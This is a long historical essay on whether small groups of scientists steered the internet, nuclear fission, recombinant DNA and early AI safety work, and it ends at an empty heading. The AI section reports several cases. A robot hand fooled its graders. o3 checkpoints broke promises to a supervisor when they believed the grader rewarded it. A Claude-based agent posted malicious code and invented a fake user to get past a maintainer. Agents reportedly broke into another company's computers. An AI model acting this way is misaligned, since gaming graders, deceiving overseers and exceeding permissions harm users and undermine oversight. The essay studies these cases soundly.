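Many early users hoped the internet would stay open, decentralised and free of commerce. Its engineers came from universities, shared their designs openly and invited anyone to comment. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow published a declaration telling governments they had no sovereignty over cyberspace.

By then the non-commercial network had already ended. The National Science Foundation, which ran the main American network in the 1980s, had encouraged its regional networks to find paying customers, partly to reduce costs. It withdrew its funding in 1995 and left the infrastructure to private companies. The protocols worked as well for advertising and shopping as for research.

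The internet also became less decentralised. Anyone can still set up a website or a mail server, but most people rely on a few large companies for search, social media, email and hosting. This concentration has even helped IPv6 spread. More than half of the website hosts in a 2026 survey were reachable over IPv6, mostly because a few big providers had adopted it, according to CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*.

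Governments have also been able to control the network within their borders. Cloudflare reports that Iran restored access in the second quarter of 2026 after an 88-day blackout, while Sudan repeatedly shut down the internet during school exams. Vermeer suggests that a different system for website names might have made censorship harder. But no naming system would have helped much against a blackout, because a government that controls the cables and the companies operating them can cut people off.

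Some of the early culture survived. Engineers still develop the internet's standards in public, and they once refused an American government request for protocol changes that would make wiretapping easier. People can still launch a new service without permission from the network's operators, as Tim Berners-Lee did with the web in 1991. These habits lasted where engineers kept control of the standards, but that control gave them little say over who owned the services or governed the users.

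| Feature | Was it open? | Did a small group decide it? | Did it last? | Could people have known better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | Yes, although some packet network was likely | Largely, ARPA and its contractors | Yes, since 1983 | Partly, they saw the value of linking networks but did not plan for business |
| 32-bit addresses | Yes | Yes, Cerf | Yes, with IPv6 now used alongside them | Yes, colleagues proposed longer ones |
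| No built-in encryption | Partly, given secrecy and slow computers | Partly, ARPA and the National Security Agency | Not on the web, where a later layer supplied it | Partly, engineers knew the need but not yet a practical method |
| Unverified senders and routes | Probably | Partly, several groups of engineers | Yes, with incomplete repairs | Partly, the risk was clear but not the scale |
| Non-commercial, decentralised use | Doubtful once companies could profit | Only while the government paid | Mostly not | No, few foresaw platforms or national shutdowns |

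Vermeer uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they see the effects, the technology is hard to change. The shortage of internet addresses fits only the second half of the dilemma, because several engineers foresaw it while change was still easy. Web encryption fits the first half better than the second, because companies added it successfully after hundreds of millions of people were already online.

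Bommasani and colleagues are therefore right that some early choices about the internet were hard to undo, but addresses are a better example of this than the Morris worm. They also acknowledge that AI developers have more control over how people use their systems than the internet's designers had. That control could make early safeguards easier to introduce, but it could also make early mistakes easier to correct, which would make waiting less harmful.

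## Scientists who tried to steer nuclear physics and genetic engineering

Some physicists in 1939 and some biologists in 1974 wanted to stop their own discoveries from causing harm, whereas most of the people who designed keyboards, railways and networks wanted something that worked or sold. These scientists are the closest precedent for people who work on AI safety, and their letters and reports show what they hoped to achieve.

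### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits an atom releases more than one new neutron. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

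Szilard's colleagues had good reasons to ignore him. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and pointed out that nobody at the time of the patent knew of a reaction that behaved as Szilard needed. Szilard wanted to start his search with iridium, which is fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table.

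In January 1939, news reached New York of the discovery of nuclear fission, which offered a possible way to produce a chain reaction. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and believed that a cautious scientist should play down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought caution meant assuming that it would happen.

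On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, a number that would help show whether a chain reaction was possible. The Columbia group estimated about two and asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington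 agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot refused. He believed in open science, thought nuclear power stations were much closer than bombs, and might have had trouble raising money if others published first. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the main result. Szilard cabled to correct the mistake, but Joliot published anyway. His team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April 1939, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

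Like the southern American railways, the laboratories needed to act together, but they could arrange this only by telegram. Each would have lost little if all of them had kept quiet about their discoveries, but a laboratory that did so alone would have lost the credit for its own.

American physicists succeeded a year later. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element suitable as a nuclear fuel. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process without seeing its importance. Protests from other scientists helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a review committee. Journal editors sent Breit their papers on fission, and his committee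 decided which ones could appear. He told the editors that he expected to publish withheld work eventually, with its original date.

By then France was falling to the German army, and physicists who had opposed secrecy accepted it. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium in California that December, and Inference reports that the details stayed out of print until after the war.

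### The graphite measurement

The strongest claim that this secrecy changed history concerns graphite as a reactor moderator. In April 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that graphite absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard wanted to withhold the figure, and a senior colleague eventually persuaded Fermi to agree. German physicists later concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. In 1976 Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

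In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. The table gives their corrected figures. Lower absorption is better, and the last column gives the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities combined.

| Material | Neutron absorption (millibarns) | Impurities (parts per million of boron) |
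|---|---|---|
| Best German graphite, 1941 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American graphite, probably the kind Fermi tested in 1940 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| American graphite purified for the first reactor, 1942 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | None |

Walther Bothe, who ran the main German experiment in January 1941, overestimated how many neutrons carbon itself absorbs. But he was right that the graphite he could get was unsuitable. Its impurities absorbed about five times as many neutrons as those in the graphite the Americans eventually used. The Americans made theirs from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and their government gave the work the highest wartime priority. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, three months before Fermi's measurement.

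The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron without Fermi's help in the spring of 1941. A German army review in February 1942 acknowledged it but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. German scientists might have looked for boron sooner if they had seen the American figure, but they still would not have had better coke. The figure's possible effect on Soviet research, which also neglected graphite at first, is harder to judge.

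Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion about the whole campaign in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

At best, secrecy could have delayed other countries' bombs. A delay can have lasting effects if it decides who wins a war, but there is little evidence that this one did. The campaign's clearest lasting effect, which nobody intended, was the government secrecy that grew out of it. Wellerstein describes how the physicists' self-censorship developed between 1939 and 1943 into review by journals, then secrecy under civilian officials, and finally military secrecy. The people who built these systems expected them to be temporary,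 and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

Wellerstein considers this more important than the famous letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The letter led to a small research committee, but the push to build a bomb came from a 1941 British report that persuaded the American science administrator Vannevar Bush. Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter.

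### The failure of international control

Scientists also tried to prevent an arms race. In August 1944, Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate joint control of it. His appeal mainly led Roosevelt to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Joint control briefly became American policy after the war.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how this happened. In March 1946 a group of experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own all uranium mines and carry out every activity that could lead to a weapon. It would spread its plants across several countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. The United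 States would hand over its bombs in stages.

President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. His version, the Baruch Plan, removed the great powers' veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment. It also required a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States had to give up anything important. The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with all bombs destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended its chances of adoption.

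Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several causes would each have been enough to make it fail. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb Soviet facilities. Stalin was already committed to building a weapon, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

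The scientists correctly foresaw the arms race. They were too optimistic about some remedies, such as treating reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, which does not work reliably for plutonium. But their main difficulty was that they could only write proposals, and two rival governments made the decisions.

States introduced more durable controls later. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Under the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections. The treaty suited both superpowers because they could keep their own weapons while discouraging other countries from acquiring them.

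President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Military alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back, so the gap between forecast and outcome does not measure the treaty's effect. An earlier American programme to share peaceful nuclear technology probably accelerated the spread of weapons, though it also produced important parts of the inspection system. The controls have limited the number of nuclear-armed states much better than the number of weapons. In *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, Glaser (2025) reported that the number of weapons was rising again for the first time since the Cold War.

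### A pause in genetic engineering

Biologists kept much more control over their own rules. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The laboratory planned to put the combined, or recombinant, DNA into living *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg stopped the experiment after asking colleagues for advice.

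*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) reports that Herbert Boyer presented a method at a 1973 meeting that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the meeting asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on the experiments that worried them most, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Some scientists disagreed with the pause, but everyone seems to have observed it (Grace 2015).

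The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when about 140 academic researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books article *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric also attended, as did journalists. The scientists recommended resuming most research under four levels of precaution, depending on the estimated risk, and postponing the most dangerous experiments.

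The precautions were of two kinds. Physical containment meant safer working habits, protective cabinets and, for the riskiest work, sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that should not survive outside the laboratory.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, issued guidelines based on these ideas. Laboratories had to follow them to keep their NIH grants, and each institution had to set up a local committee to review its experiments. Companies had no such obligation but followed the guidelines too.

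The feared organisms did not appear, and the NIH began to loosen the rules in 1978. By 2015 the rules placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. The organisers had expected this, since they thought better evidence would allow lighter precautions.

### What the precautions achieved

The absence of disasters does not show that the precautions worked, or that they were foolish, because a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify preparing for it. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known the risk was low.

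Grace asked how much the rules would have helped if the danger had been real. If organisms escaped about once a month and the rules halved the chance of an escape, the rules would have prevented half the harm from organisms that caused only stomach aches. But if a single escape could destroy civilisation, the rules would have delayed the disaster by about a month. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed.

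The guidelines did improve general laboratory safety. The field was attracting people from other disciplines who had never learned to handle microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. Berg and the geneticist George Church both regard better safety practice as one of Asilomar's most important results.

The procedures outlasted the original restrictions. Local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees, still review experiments at American universities. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* traces the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide back to Asilomar. American health officials were already sorting microbes into hazard classes before the meeting, so it was not the only source of those levels.

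Local politics also produced lasting rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, temporarily banned some of the research in 1976, then regulated it with advice from a board of mostly non-scientists. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), a workshop report on a newer biological risk, credits these rules with attracting the company Biogen because they were clear and stable. The rules may have helped, but Harvard and MIT would have been a strong attraction anyway.

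### Who decided, and what they left out

Critics of Asilomar object that the people with the most to gain from the research wrote the rules for it. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, all leading participants, noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe while worrying about other people's. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work.

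The organisers also controlled the result closely. They planned to issue the recommendations without a vote, but participants insisted on one and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly. The organisers then edited the text and refused to publish one working group's dissent at length. The historian Sheldon Krimsky attributed this refusal to fear that visible disagreement would invite outside control. Many participants openly wanted to avoid legislation.

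The agenda excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, and Krimsky complained that it also ignored commercial uses. Berg and another organiser, David Baltimore, thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may be right that 140 biologists could not have settled the ethics of altering humans in a few days. But the omission of weapons was serious. During the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering, and guidelines for grant holders in America could not constrain it.

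The fiftieth-anniversary summit at Asilomar in February 2025 had a wider agenda than the 1975 meeting. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that participants discussed biological weapons and engineered organisms released deliberately into soil or water. The original containment levels don't suit organisms meant for release, so one working group suggested a parallel set of environmental safety levels. The summit's requests, which it called entreaties, have no force unless funders or governments adopt them.

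### Why some efforts worked

The number of people involved mattered less than whether someone could make them all comply. Only a few laboratories could measure fission neutrons in 1939, yet a single refusal in Paris defeated the plan to withhold their results. In 1940, almost every important American physics paper passed through a few journals, so Breit needed only a few editors to agree. The NIH had similar power over biologists through its grants.

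Shared beliefs helped too. The physicists disliked secrecy but accepted it because they feared Germany, and many biologists had lived through the campus protests over science's role in the Vietnam War. The biologists also had selfish reasons to cooperate. On the last evening at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained that scientists and their universities might be liable if their organisms hurt anyone. The talk frightened the audience, and the participants agreed on recommendations the next day.

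The successful efforts required scientists to give up little. Physicists who withheld papers at Breit's request could still claim priority later, and the biologists gave up certain experiments for about seven months. The failed Baruch Plan asked the United States to surrender its most powerful weapon and the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors.

These differences explain most of the results on the four tests. Once scientists everywhere knew about fission, somebody was likely to build a bomb, so the only open questions were who would have it first and who would control it. Szilard, Bohr and Bush foresaw the arms race remarkably well but had very little agency. The biologists had agency, and the form of oversight was open, since Congress might have imposed stricter rules. Their committees and procedures have lasted for fifty years. They foresaw the hazards less well, but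 they recognized that their estimates might be wrong and wrote rules that the NIH could change as evidence arrived.

Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a small group can shape how a society supervises a new technology. It is weaker evidence that such a group can prevent a catastrophe, because probably none would have happened anyway. Asilomar also concerned experiments that biologists could already do. Grace looked for signs that the organisers had prepared for any danger more than fifteen years away and found none.

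## Early AI safety work in research and in companies

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, the first people to work on AI safety were preparing for systems that did not exist. A few years after Garfinkel's 2018 talk, there were still only a few hundred of them. Yet they developed a method that helped turn language models into chat assistants, and people who shared their worries helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

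This is a lot of influence for such a small group, but the people involved disagree about whether it made AI any safer.

### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise a score called the reward. This works well for a game with points, but nobody can write a formula for a tidy kitchen or a helpful answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a method that lets people define the goal by comparing examples of the program's behaviour. Its six authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and presented the method partly as a step towards AI systems whose goals match what people want.

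A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If clips A and B score *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)),

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance and a lead of two points means 88 percent. The first program practises to raise its score from the reward model, while people keep comparing new clips. Because the reward model does most of the judging, people had to give feedback on less than 1 percent of what the program did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

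OpenAI's safety researchers then applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the result, called InstructGPT. People preferred a small version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When both models were full size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. That fell to 71 percent when the original model's prompt included worked examples, so prompting alone could produce part of the gain.

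OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It used nearly the same training method and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Other companies soon trained their chatbots in similar ways. The influence of the 2017 work is therefore easy to trace, and it reached a mass market in less than six years.

### Whether others would have done it anyway

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited work on learning from human ratings and rankings going back several years, and acknowledged that two papers from 2012 and 2014 had used the same basic approach. Their main contribution was making the approach work with large neural networks and a practical amount of human effort. Someone else would probably have done this eventually, so the dispute is mostly about how much later that would have been.

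Christiano defended the research in early 2023. He recalled that before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they were not interested in the problems that would come afterwards. He wanted to get the simple version of this training working so that people could move on to harder versions, in which AI systems help people judge answers they can't check alone. He had always expected someone to develop the simple version eventually. He guessed that his work on it and on early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

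Critics replied that the method had mainly sped up product development. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners by saying offensive things, and human feedback gave companies a precise way to discourage this. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by $10 billion and attributed most of its success to the method. Christiano believed that training on good example conversations would have worked almost as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models had become.

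Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing once it was clear that the critic was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of yearly investment as AI spending. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT could have added 2 to 5 percent to that. But he thought withholding it would have delayed powerful AI by only one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. The critic expected much of the extra money to go directly into building more general systems, and worried that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other.

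Two other chatbots from the same period offer some inconclusive evidence. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users in February 2023, which the critic took as a sign of what happens without human feedback. But outsiders were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it, and another participant in the debate thought Microsoft had trained it badly. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, two months before ChatGPT came out. This is weak evidence of independent discovery, because Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Sparrow paper, had earlier led OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models.

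The strong commercial motive and the earlier papers suggest that the method would have arrived within a few years anyway. Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up research he had hoped for did not work well until models became far larger. He had misjudged the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. This weakens the case that an early start was valuable, since others might have developed the basic method by the time its successors became practical.

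### Learning to please the grader

The 2017 researchers found that people had to keep giving feedback throughout training, because otherwise the program could exploit weaknesses in the reward model. OpenAI also publicised a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the person watching as if it was grasping the object.

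A model disposed to do what its developers intend and a model disposed to seek a high grade will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse.

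Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Stage of training | Believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late version kept its word depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of this trend varied by test.

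This run included no safety training, so it doesn't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. The graders were also automated, unlike the human judges of 2017. But both methods reward a model for doing what a grader approves of, so a model that predicts its graders well can pass the same tests as an honest one. Højmark and colleagues think more of the usual safety training may not fix the problem.

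Christiano has since become one of the more prominent people warning about this kind of training. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano 2026), he wrote that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and called these numbers a rough statement of belief.

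By November Christiano sounded more alarmed. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. In a lecture in Toronto that month, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described learning from human feedback as a temporary band-aid.

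His example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public site. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable.

Christiano had said all along that simple versions of human feedback would run into difficulties and might not work at all, so the warning doesn't mean that he now rejects his early work. Human feedback clearly made chatbots more useful and less offensive. But its benefit against the danger he had in mind when he developed it depended on better methods arriving in time, and he does not think they have.

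### Three companies founded by worried people

Concern about dangerous AI played a part in starting DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, was the first to study the risk full time. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's concerns, also invested in DeepMind.

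Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could realistically stop people from building advanced AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others launched OpenAI that December. Altman later said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had wanted neither result, and he now campaigns to stop the development of advanced AI.

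Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. Tallinn led the first funding round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to AI safety work, led the second. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that the founders wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The aim was for rivals to compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". Supporters of this plan often cite Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up its models responsibly, which other developers imitated.

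Critics instead see a pattern of worried people starting new competitors because they did not trust the existing ones. This pattern continued after Anthropic with Musk's xAI in 2023 and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024. The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb in the 1940s had reasoned similarly about Germany.

Safety researchers also helped build the models. Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He told a journalist in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation with people about their values. That goal was also a reason to make models larger. Four of Anthropic's founders co-wrote a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Christiano thought this kind of help was a stronger argument against the early safety community than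 anything to do with human feedback.

### What would have happened without them

People who have tried to estimate the acceleration disagree by a factor of several hundred, partly because they are estimating different things.

| What the guess covers | Who made it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
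| The release of ChatGPT | A critic of his research | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Safety-minded people working at OpenAI | A defender of one of OpenAI's early funders | 6 months to 3 years |
| OpenAI's existence | A critic of Anthropic | At least a few years, for a product like ChatGPT |

The argument that OpenAI's founders had a large effect is based on other companies' inaction. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but its leaders rejected an internal proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. They changed their minds only after ChatGPT's release. Chinese companies also held back until OpenAI had shown that such a product could attract customers. If OpenAI's founders had not been unusually convinced that general AI was possible, these companies might have waited years longer.

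However, Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 and chose not to release it widely. Chips were also becoming cheaper and more powerful regardless of what OpenAI did. On this view, someone would soon have noticed that larger models worked better. Many people contributed to the result, and no single group could have prevented it.

A third possibility is that AI would have started later but advanced faster. Companies would have had much more computing power by the time they discovered what AI could do, and nobody would have spent the previous decade studying the risks. Safety teams and outside evaluators might have come after the dangerous models. One writer wrote a detailed story about this scenario but said none of it was evidence.

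The first account has the best support for the years up to 2022, because firms with the necessary talent and money did hold back. It can't establish how long they would have kept holding back. A speed-up of several months to a few years seems plausible, and there is little reason to think the early safety community determined whether advanced AI would exist.

On Ord's reasoning, such a change in timing usually matters less than a change in form, but it would matter a great deal here if safety research needed the lost time. The founders may also have affected the form of the industry, since executives at several leading companies openly discuss catastrophic risks. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development. This shows that the concerns spread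 within the industry, but not that the companies became safer. The signatories complained that competition discouraged any one company from slowing down.

### OpenAI's nonprofit control

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit so that it would not have to make money for shareholders. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could accept investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the founders capped what investors could earn, limiting the first investors to 100 times their money.

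Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, granted the nonprofit OpenAI $30 million in 2017, mainly to gain influence. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board for the next few years. He later acknowledged that OpenAI had sped up AI, which left less time to prepare, but thought it cared more about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021. In OpenAI's (2021) announcement, co-founder Greg Brockman praised her thinking about AI's long-term risks.

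On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do so, but almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

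The directors formally controlled the organisation, but the people and computers it depended on could go elsewhere. In 1983, by contrast, ARPA could disconnect anyone who refused to adopt TCP/IP. The directors also hurt their position by giving few details in public. Their stated complaint was about honesty, so the crisis is a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But it showed how hard it would be for a board to act against the staff and the main investor.

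In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. State attorneys general oversee charities in the United States, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after talks with those of California and Delaware. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns.

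The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. According to comments under Christiano's statement, it owns 26 percent of the shares but appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it, and the nonprofit must tell California's attorney general in advance about any important change to the committee's power.

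The nonprofit therefore kept formal control of the company, but the cap on profits was removed. It is less clear how independent the nonprofit remained. Before Christiano's appointment in September 2026, nine people, including Altman, sat on both boards, and only one director of the nonprofit had no vote on the company's board. The power to halt releases may also come too late for the danger that worries Christiano most, because a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

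The early decision to create a charity mattered in a way its founders probably did not plan. The directors whom safety funders had helped to appoint could not make their own decision last. But two state officials later preserved nonprofit control, because the law gave them authority over a charity's assets that they would not have had over an ordinary start-up's.

### A six-week delay at Anthropic

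Anthropic offers a more direct test of whether people with early safety concerns can use their position in a company to act on them. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work.

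Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision. OpenAI had paused its training a few months earlier, but only after its agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's decision is harder to explain as damage control than OpenAI's pause, so it is better evidence that a company's leaders acted on their beliefs.

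The six-week pause in pretraining is a significant competitive setback for Anthropic. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the pause probably does little to delay dangerous AI, because other companies can continue training and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

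Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI during the first 14 days after training. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. Each wait slows researchers only a little because they can keep using the previous model, but the delays can add up because the wait applies to every new model. The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticized the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

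These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself. They also leave out what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of work prevented the theft of a powerful model, that could matter much more than the delay. Christiano told Patel that weak security was one reason companies would struggle to slow down later, since a rival could steal whatever they held back.

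In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the announcement on behalf of the AI Futures Project as a step in the right direction, but thought that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. A company that is a few months ahead can't bring that about alone. Anthropic's delay would achieve more if rivals or governments copied it, but then the influence would come from their decisions as well as Anthropic's.

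### Applying the four tests

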